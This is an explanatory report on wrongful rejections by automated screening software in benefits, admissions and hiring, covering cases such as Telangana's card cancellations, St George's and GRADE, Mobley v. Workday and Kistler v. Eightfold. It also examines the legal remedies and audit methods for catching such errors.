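Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications without notifying the households. The activist S. Q. Masood took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which ordered the state in April 2022 to verify the cancelled cards in the field. About 492,000 households applied for this second check. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 of the households (7.5%) eligible.

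Al Jazeera's journalists concluded that at least 7.5% of the cards had been wrongly cancelled, but that is the rate among applications processed by then. About three quarters of the affected households did not apply. Some probably knew that they no longer qualified, but the members of others may have moved, died or never heard of the court's order. The rate for all cancellations would be only 0.8% if no other household was eligible, but it could be well above 7.5% if the poorest families were the least likely to apply. Officials also judged eligibility years after the cancellations, by which time a family's finances might have improved or worsened. Some cards were cancelled before the state began to use Samagra Vedika, so the software cannot account for all the cancellations.

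Even so, more than 15,000 households went without subsidised food that officials later agreed they were entitled to, in some cases probably for years. The state would have detected the problem if it had checked a small random sample before cancelling any cards. If officials had visited 1,000 randomly chosen households from those marked and found 75 eligible, they would have known the error rate to within about two percentage points.

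## What is known about automated screening in admissions?

Most published tests of admissions software measure how closely it matches human selectors' decisions, not whether the applicants it rejects would have done well. Two older systems, at a London medical school and a Texas computer science department, show how much such a test can miss. A newer tool, used in American medical training, has displayed incorrect grades to reviewers. Admissions should still be easier to research than hiring, because many rejected applicants enroll elsewhere and leave a record there.

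### Removing applicants and reordering the queue

| What the software does | Can it remove an applicant? |
|---|---|
| Recommends interview or rejection | Yes, unless someone reads the files it rejects |
| Ranks files for review | Only if reviewers stop early or read low-ranked files less carefully |
| Scores essays or whole applications | Only if the school sets a cut-off or relies on the scores |
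| Extracts grades from transcripts | Not directly, but a wrong grade can put a reviewer off |
| Predicts who would accept an offer | Not directly, but a school may pass over a good applicant who seems unlikely to come |

Software that recommends rejections is still uncommon in medical schools. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a list from a company that helps applicants with their essays, confirms only two American schools that use it. The model at the Zucker School of Medicine recommends an interview or a rejection, or leaves the decision to staff. It narrows about 5,000 applications a year to between 1,500 and 2,000 for the committee. The model at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine sorts applicants into invite, hold and reject.

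Other tools help reviewers group, score or search applications. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims explored using machine learning instead of standardised tests to divide college applicants into groups for review. According to GradPilot, Liaison, which runs application services for many health professions, launched a tool in March 2026 that calculates a predictive score for each applicant. Awesome Capital's *The Future of Residency* (2025) describes a keyword search that helps directors of medical training programmes find applicants with ties to their area, who may be more likely to want a place there.

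Ranking applications can amount to rejecting some of them when time is short. If a committee has 1,000 ranked files and time to read only 400, the software has in effect rejected the 600 ranked lowest.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to do the first reading of applications. The school rejected about three quarters of its applicants at this stage and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first reading decided most cases. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the school's assessors chose applicants and designed the program to imitate them. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

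The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls discovering this as a member of staff in November 1986, while walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier asked the administrator to enter one applicant as male and "Caucasian", and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When the same applicant was entered as female and "non-Caucasian", the score was 37, which meant rejection. An official inquiry later found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being female worsened it by three on average. These penalties add up to the 18-point difference that Collier saw.

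Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the UK's race discrimination law. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is up to 3% of all applicants, or up to 4% of those rejected without an interview.

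If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers. Over the four years the school used the program, that comes to as many as 240 lost interviews and 170 lost offers. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and by the time of the editorial it had offered places to three.

The estimate of 60 covers people who would have got an interview if their name or sex had been different. It leaves out anyone the program missed because the assessors it imitated were poor judges of who would make a good doctor. The 1979 test could not have revealed either kind of error, because a program that copied all the assessors' mistakes would have scored 100%. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected bias already in the system and did not introduce any.

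St George's student numbers did not reveal the problem, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. A committee at St George's had also reviewed the program and let it continue. The effect became obvious within minutes once Collier could change two details on a file and run it again. This test can't be done with a human selector, who remembers the first reading.

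Abandoning one program did not end this kind of discrimination. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* covers 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests selectors were reacting to names.

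### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a classifier called GRADE to help select doctoral students from 2013 to 2019. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years, each labelled with the committee's decision. GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit a new applicant and converted it to a score between 0 and 5. It used grades, test scores, previous universities, research area and the wording of recommendation letters, but not publications or awards. Its training data did not include how students did after admission.

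In 2013 GRADE sorted 588 applicants into three groups by score: 27 likely admissions (above 4.4), 148 possible admissions (between 3.83 and 4.4) and 413 likely rejections (3.83 or below). Only the middle group automatically got a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For the other two, a committee member spent about four minutes checking for things the model left out, such as publications, awards or a referee's reputation. A member who disagreed with GRADE did a full review.

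The committee decided 362 files with only a check. At most 27 of these were high-scoring, so the committee rejected at least 335 applicants without a full review, about two thirds of the 496 it rejected. Under the old system, every file received at least two full reviews.

Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549, a saving of 74%. The estimate leaves out 150 full reviews that committee members did against instructions. Counting those at 20 minutes each would reduce the saving to about 64%. The developers report that the extra reviews did not affect the outcome. This is only mildly reassuring about the quick checks, because the files were not a random sample and the reviewers could see GRADE's score.

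The main evidence that GRADE was safe has the same problem. GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections, but a "false rejection" here means an applicant GRADE would have rejected and the committee admitted. The committee saw the scores before deciding, so if a low score persuaded a reviewer to reject a good applicant, the test counted that as a correct prediction. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a low score would inevitably bias a reader, so one human check was not a convincing safeguard. Reviewers did not see the scores in a 2012 trial run, which would have been a fairer test, but the detailed evaluation covers 2013.

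The checks caught some errors. When GRADE's score differed from a reviewer's, GRADE's was usually too low. The largest gaps were for applicants with GRADE scores between 1 and 2 and reviewer scores between 2 and 4, perhaps because GRADE could not account for their publications. The committee still rejected many of these applicants.

The developers also tested GRADE with gender, ethnicity and national origin as inputs. It gave all three zero weight, and they concluded that the committee's decisions rested on academic merit. The result does not establish this, because GRADE's learning method drops features that add little once the others are known, and an applicant's previous university could carry much of the same information. Critics pointed out that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities.

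The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but announced this only in December, in a tweet during an online talk by GRADE's developers that had drawn criticism. The department said it stopped because GRADE could encode bias, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). A university spokesperson later said that changes in data and software had made the system too difficult to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but neither explanation includes a count of good applicants whom the department had rejected. Inside Higher Ed quotes a researcher who was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited GRADE's effects.

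### Current tools in medical training

After medical school, American doctors apply for residency, a period of supervised hospital training. In July 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gave all residency programmes on its application service free access to Cortex, a review platform from the company Thalamus. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, so Cortex extracts grades for the main hospital placements from transcripts and displays them in a comparable form.

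Some of the grades that Cortex extracted from transcripts were wrong. On October 6, Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) acknowledged a small number of reports of inaccurate grades and said that programmes could not use the extracted grades to filter, sort or automatically reject applicants. Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to text recognition problems caused by poor-quality or misaligned documents. The company had received 10 reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and said that in every case reviewers had found the correct grade in the official records.

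Those 10 reports cannot show how often reviewers relied on a wrong grade, because a reviewer could notice an error only by comparing the extracted grade with the transcript. A reviewer who saw a poor grade and moved on to the next applicant would not have known there was an error to report. Thalamus had also decided not to email all applicants, to avoid causing panic, so most had no reason to ask whether their grades were correct.

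Thalamus says the extracted grades are now more than 99.3% accurate. At an error rate of 0.7% per grade, about 5% of applicants with seven extracted grades would have at least one wrong, assuming errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in transcripts from certain schools, so they would affect fewer applicants but harm each one more. The company did not give an accuracy rate for the first weeks of the season, when some programmes were already choosing whom to interview. GradPilot reports that a peer-reviewed audit found persistent errors.

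It is harder to establish whether Cortex does more than display information. Futurism, drawing on a report in Wired, describes an applicant named Markey who suspected that Cortex had hurt his chances because he had taken medical leave. His experiments suggested that the software gave lower grades to applications that described such leave as voluntary. Thalamus denied scoring or ranking any applicants that season. Markey's experiments can't settle the matter without records of what the reviewers saw. Thalamus' *AI Hub* lists grade normalisation in Cortex as a use of AI, but its entry for Cortex states that no AI features are currently in use.

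The evidence on the two medical school models is more systematic, but most of it again concerns agreement with human screeners. GradPilot reports an accuracy of 88% for Zucker's model alone. The Zucker researchers warned that reducing the variation between reviewers might make systemic bias worse. NYU ran a randomised trial in 2019 on about 3,700 applications. Its model and its faculty recommended interviews at similar rates, but this doesn't show that they chose equally good applicants. The school could test that by comparing how the two sets of interviewees did at interview and later in their studies.

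In a 2024 comparison cited by GradPilot, an AI and a residency programme's director agreed on only 7.3% of selections. Using the AI instead of the director would have changed who got through, but the comparison doesn't show which of them chose better.

### Following the people who were turned away

Universities are better placed than employers to find out how rejected applicants did, because many of those applicants enrol in the same subject elsewhere and education records can show whether they finished. Most American medical students also take the same national licensing exams wherever they study.

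Suppose a medical school traces 1,000 rejected applicants and finds that 600 studied medicine elsewhere, of whom 540 qualified and 60 did not, while 400 never studied medicine. If the other schools were equally demanding, between 540 and 940 of the 1,000 were suitable, because the suitability of the 400 is unknown. Without tracing, the range would have been 0 to 1,000. Many of the suitable applicants would have been rejected anyway for lack of places, so the school would learn more by comparing rejected applicants' later exam results with those of the weakest students it accepted. If rejected applicants of a certain kind did better, the school could have made better choices.

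Tracing alone can still mislead if rejection itself changes the outcome, as in the earlier credit card example. A rejected applicant might, for instance, give up on university. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, avoids this problem. Suppose a university sets its cut-off at 70 points but makes exceptions, so it admits 80% of applicants with 70 points and 30% of those with 69. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second eventually earn a degree somewhere, a difference of 50 percentage points in admission has produced a difference of 5 percentage points in degrees. Admission therefore raised a borderline applicant's chance of a degree by 10 percentage points. The method assumes that applicants on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike, so it fails if they can adjust their own scores to get over it. Unlike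 the comparison of strict and lenient screeners, it works with a single screener and a fixed cut-off.

*The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Zimmerman, 2014) compared students whose school grades were just above or just below the level required by a large public university in Florida. Those just above were much more likely to attend any university. For these borderline students, admission raised earnings by an estimated 22% between 8 and 14 years after high school, which more than covered the cost of going to college. The gains were largest for men and for students who had qualified for free school lunches.

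Zimmerman's study tests an admission rule based on grades, not an AI tool. It shows that rejection reduced the earnings of applicants just below the threshold, which is a reason to consider lowering the threshold if the university can find more places. The study does not estimate the effect for applicants far below the threshold, and higher earnings are not the same as success in the course.

A university could apply the same method to software. GRADE had a suitable cut-off at 3.83, since applicants just above it got a full review and those just below got a quick check. If the committee admitted noticeably more of those just above, applicants were probably losing places because of the quick check. The 588 applicants in a single season would have been too few, but seven seasons might have been enough.

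No published study appears to have made such a comparison for GRADE or any current admissions tool, or to have traced the applicants a tool rejected. Nor has anyone published a miss rate for these tools based on applicants' later success. Some of the outcomes needed to calculate one probably exist already, because most of the people NYU turned down in its 2019 trial who went to medical school elsewhere will have finished by now.

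## Can rejected people find out what happened and challenge it?

People refused a public benefit can often find out why and challenge the decision, but people rejected for a job usually cannot. An agency that refuses a benefit generally has to give a reason and offer a hearing, and a claimant who wins gets the money. An employer in the United States can usually reject an applicant without explanation. European law gives applicants more rights. Two American lawsuits are testing whether older laws cover screening software. Most American protections for applicants concern discrimination, so they do little for a suitable person rejected by mistake.

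### What an individual remedy needs

To overturn a wrongful rejection, people have to know that they were rejected and that software was involved. They need a reason for the decision, evidence that it was wrong, and enough time and money to contest it. They also have to win while the opportunity still exists. If 1,000 people are wrongly rejected and 60% of those remaining meet each of these six requirements, about 47 get a remedy.

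Patients whom a screener passes over for a clinical trial usually can't begin a challenge, because nobody tells them. Job applicants may get a rejection or hear nothing, and they have to guess whether software was involved. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, received some rejections within hours of applying, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Such speed is a reason for suspicion, but a simple filter that checks for a required licence could reject someone just as quickly and be correct.

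Benefit claimants are better protected. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that agencies must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare payments. But a hearing helps only people who understand what they are contesting, and the federal reviews of food assistance found many notices that were inaccurate or unclear. An agency can still pay a benefit months late, whereas an employer has usually filled the job by then. A rejected job applicant who wins in court is more likely to get money or a fairer process next time than to get the job.

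### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Medicare Advantage, the private option within the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has good data on appeals. Its insurers require doctors to get approval in advance for some treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that insurers had fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff.

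The share of all denials that were wrong could be lower than the roughly 80% reversed on appeal, because people choose which denials to appeal and doctors are more likely to spend time on a strong case. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. The share could also be higher, if the sickest patients or those with the least help are least able to appeal.

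The insurers reversed about 306,000 denials, or 9.6% of the total. Nobody reconsidered the 88.3% without an appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%, assuming that every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes, but here an expert could settle most cases by reading the file.

In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. The 13% and 82% figures come from different years and use different standards, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but 13% is a much better estimate of the error rate among rejections.

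Appeals can still help identify what went wrong. If many successful appeals involve the same missing form, the insurer can fix that problem without knowing the overall error rate. However, a low number of appeals is not evidence that decisions are accurate.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was turned down every time. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

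The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. For the age claim, he has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and show that the practice caused the disparity. An employer can still defend such a practice, for instance by showing that it is necessary for the job or, in an age case, that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

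Mobley is suing Workday, the vendor, and not the hundred or so employers. US discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because employers had plausibly handed over to it some of the work of deciding whom to reject and whom to advance, which they used to do themselves.

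Under this theory, the maker of a spreadsheet is not liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies the same limit to Workday, so someone whom an employer screened out by its own criteria has no claim against Workday merely because the software carried out the instruction. When a badly chosen rule filter causes wrongful rejections, the employer alone may be responsible.

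#### What the court certified, and who joined

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. At this stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations, not proof, and the only direct result was that other applicants could be told about the case.

The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The order defines this as Workday's AI scoring, sorting, ranking or screening an application and not recommending hiring, after which either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. One Workday tool compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. Judge Lin did not decide whether a match below "strong" counts as a denied recommendation.

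Workday objected that the group would be too large. It told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its platform during the period. That total is larger than the number its AI rejected, because it includes applications that people turned down after reading them and applications to employers that had switched the AI features off. It also includes applicants under 40, and one person may have sent hundreds of applications. Judge Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

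Notifying the right people was difficult because applicants don't know which employers used the AI. The plaintiffs suggested that applicants pick out the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected, and in August 2025 the court allowed it to give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled AI features, so that the administrator could check who was eligible, according to the trade publication HR Dive. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* announced a deadline of March 7, 2026 for joining the lawsuit.

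More than 15,000 people joined the case. If 100 million people were eligible, about one in 6,700 joined. The true number is unknown and could be far smaller, but most of the people affected probably did not join, either because they never heard of the case or because they had little to gain.

#### The rulings of 2026

Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Judge Lin rejected the argument on March 6, as HR Dive (2026) reports, but a higher court could accept it, which would end the age claim regardless of the evidence.

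On June 22 the judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants outside the state can rely on that law. In California, an agent is also directly liable for its own conduct, and the plaintiffs need not first prove that each employer broke the law. The judge let one plaintiff argue that software can infer illness from work gaps such as medical leave. She threw out a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

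In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

#### How little a rejected applicant can prove

The November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show the problem of evidence. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, more than four in five of the employers they complained about had not enabled any of these features.

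These are one side's arguments, and the comparison is crude. Two groups of employers can both reject most applicants and still differ in how often they reject older ones, so a proper comparison would need each group's rejection rates by age for similar jobs. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data do not include it. The court had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used as a substitute.

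A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to figures the plaintiffs cite. An applicant with that average chance each time would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row. An applicant with a 2% chance each time would be rejected 100 times in a row about 13% of the time, even if the software had no bias or fault. Applicants can't tell which chance is closer to their own.

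The vendor may hold better evidence, but applicants cannot always get it. Law360 reports that a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. The privilege lets companies get candid legal advice, but it can also keep the most relevant tests of a company's software out of a case about that software.

The plaintiffs could win completely without the court identifying a single wrongful rejection. Applicants who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice don't have to show that they were qualified, because the legal injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when individuals ask for damages.

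### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the main US laws on job discrimination, at first supported Mobley, backing him when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. It cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

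In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, arguing that the theory pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued over statistics. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on the theory. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the law they are meant to enforce. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the theory remains valid under state and federal law.

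Private lawsuits can continue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. The change mainly affects people who cannot sue on their own. The EEOC could investigate an applicant's complaint for free and demand the employer's records. Without the EEOC's help, an applicant needs a lawyer willing to work for years on a case that may depend on data the lawyer has not seen. State agencies can do some of this work, but only for people their laws cover.

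### Kistler v. Eightfold

In the other American case, Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. Eightfold's software scores job applicants for large employers. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these scores are "consumer reports", like those of credit agencies, and that applicants therefore have a right to see and correct them.

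Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) describes a "match score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. It says the software compares an applicant's skills and career with the job and with people who have done well in it, using information from the application, the employer and outside sources such as LinkedIn. It also says employers often discard low-ranked candidates before a person looks at their applications. According to the National Law Review, Eightfold says the platform works with data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

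Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when it was worried about secret and inaccurate files on people's finances and habits. If the act covers match scores, an employer would have to notify applicants in a separate document and get their written permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute an error with Eightfold, which would have to investigate.

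Applicants must get the notice before they are rejected, so the job might still be open, which is a rare advantage. But the Act does not require an employer to hold the job until a dispute is settled. For the average pymetrics position, about a thousand applicants got no recommendation, and an employer under these rules might have to send each of them a report. Employers would object to the cost, but applicants could compare their reports, which would make a fault that affected hundreds of them much easier to notice.

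It is much easier to correct a factual error than to dispute a prediction. If the software has left out a degree or merged two people's careers, as Telangana's system merged two men with similar names, the applicant can prove it. But a score of 2 may follow correctly from accurate data and still be wrong about how the person would do. According to the complaint, Eightfold trains its model on outcomes that include who got interviews, offers or jobs, so the score may partly reflect earlier recruiters' choices. An applicant who received a copy of the report would have no obvious way to tell whether it did.

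Whether the Act applies depends on what Eightfold does with the data. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) explains that in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said the Act often covers scores that employers get from third parties. The bureau considered a developer more likely to be covered if it used data from outside the employer receiving the score. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case has moved to federal court, and whether the Act covers such scores still appears undecided.

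Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove bias or show that they were the best candidates. For wilful violations, the Act allows $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. One person's claim is small, but claims for 100,000 applicants would total $10 million to $100 million, which makes the case worthwhile for lawyers. The money would compensate people for not receiving a notice, whether or not they were wrongly rejected.

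### What European law offers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives rejected applicants much of what Kistler and Bhaumik want. Applicants can get the personal data an organisation holds about them, usually free and within a month, and have inaccurate data corrected. They don't need to show discrimination or even suspect an error to request their data.

The right to correction also has limits. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, but that the candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers afterwards. By the same reasoning, an applicant can presumably correct a mistaken employment date but cannot simply replace a low assessment with a high one.

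People have stronger rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR allows such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

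An employer might try to avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve every rejection. The Court of Justice made that harder in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's score that recruiters nearly always follow. But the applicant would have to show how much the recruiters relied on it, and usually only the employer knows that.

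In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about a customer refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the court ruled that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used a person's data to reach the result. A mathematical formula is not enough, but it may help to say how different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a rejected applicant with four years' experience could spot an error if told that three years would have been enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

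The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. The Act classes many systems used in recruitment, education admissions and decisions on essential public benefits as high-risk. Organisations that use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about people will have to tell them. Someone significantly affected by a decision who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help rejected applicants when software does most of the sorting but a recruiter makes the final choice.

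The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses. The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before then. That right also does not include having the decision reconsidered, so an applicant would still need the GDPR or national law for that.

### What American states offer

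American state laws on AI screening mostly extend discrimination law, and only some give individuals rights to information or review. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. The law does not entitle a rejected person to a reason or an appeal.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 bars employers from using their reliance on automated technology as a defense against a discrimination claim. That provision took effect on October 1, 2026. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose a tool's purpose, its trade name and the kinds of data it uses. New York City already requires employers to give ten business days' notice before using certain automated tools. Applicants who receive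 this notice know that software is involved, but may still not know why it rejected them.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have gone further by entitling people who received an adverse decision to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, with support from the Justice Department, and a judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In May, the state replaced the Act with a law due to apply from January 2027. The new law appears to keep all three protections, but to require human review only where it is commercially reasonable.

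California has two sets of rules. The first, in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated hiring and requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The records matter because a lawsuit may start long after a rejection. The second, part of the state's privacy law, covers larger businesses that use software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in important decisions, including hiring and admissions. From January 1, 2027, these businesses must tell people in advance that they use such software and, on request, explain how it reached its result.

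People can also opt out of such software in some cases, but a business can refuse if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. A separate exception covers hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability, if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on that exception does not have to offer an appeal, so an applicant may get an explanation of a mistake but have no right to have it corrected.

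### Errors without discrimination

Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants in every racial, age and sex group. A wrongly rejected applicant who sued for discrimination would have no disparity between groups to point to. The table shows what each legal route could offer that applicant.

| Legal route | Does it require discrimination? | What the person could get | Position in late 2026 |
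|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate-impact claim, as in Mobley | Yes | Damages or a change to the tool | In use, but undecided for Workday |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Yes, apart from notice | Notice; damages for discrimination | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, as in Kistler | No | Notice, a copy of the report, correction of errors | Undecided for AI match scores |
| GDPR access and correction | No | Personal data, correction of facts | In force |
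| GDPR rules on automated decisions | No | Explanation, often human review | In force |
| EU AI Act | No | Explanation | High-risk duties start December 2, 2027 |
| California privacy rules | No | Notice, explanation, sometimes an appeal | Apply from January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's replacement law | No | Explanation, correction, limited human review | Due from January 2027 |
| Hearing on a US public benefit | No | The benefit, usually with back payment | In force |

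Rights to information and review help most when the mistake is about an eligibility requirement that can be checked. For example, if a program misreads a nurse's licence as expired, access to the data would reveal the error, the nurse could prove it with one document, and a human reviewer could correct it in minutes.

An employer may also choose a poor criterion, such as requiring a degree for a job that a self-taught programmer could do. A programmer rejected for lacking the degree may get a full and accurate explanation, but a reviewer who applies the same rule will confirm the rejection. In most of the United States, a private employer can require an unnecessary qualification as long as it does not unlawfully discriminate. The programmer therefore has no claim to this job, though the explanation may help with the next application.

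Predictions of future success are the hardest to contest, because an applicant whose data is correct has no document that would prove a low score wrong. A reviewer could look for strengths that the model did not consider, such as an unusual project, and might change the decision. But the applicant has to ask for that review, and most others with the same score probably will not.

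## Which audits and reviews would catch wrongful rejections?

An organisation can look for its own wrongful rejections instead of waiting for rejected people to challenge them. Most audits and reviews of screening software would not find any, because they compare groups, check only the people who passed, or use invented applicants. Re-examining a random sample of rejections finds them when reviewers can check eligibility. If the criterion is future success, the organisation has to accept some of the people the software rejected and see whether they succeed.

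| Method | What it examines | Can it find a wrongly rejected person? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate audit | The share of each group that passes | No, though a gap may show where to look |
| Human review of people who passed | Accepted cases | No |
| Human review of everyone, with the score visible | All cases | Sometimes, if reviewers are willing to overrule the software |
| Test files with known answers | Invented or edited applications | No, but it can expose a fault that causes wrongful rejections |
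| Random review of rejections | A sample of real rejections | Yes, for checkable eligibility |
| Randomised acceptance | How a few people chosen by lottery turn out | Yes, for future success |

### Selection-rate audits and Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Each audit must report the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, along with the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 116 audits found up to November 2024.

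An auditor can calculate all of these figures without knowing whether any applicant was suitable. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 190 of each are suitable. The screener passes 100 men and 100 women, including 70 suitable applicants from each group. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, about what a lottery would produce, but the screener has rejected 240 suitable people.

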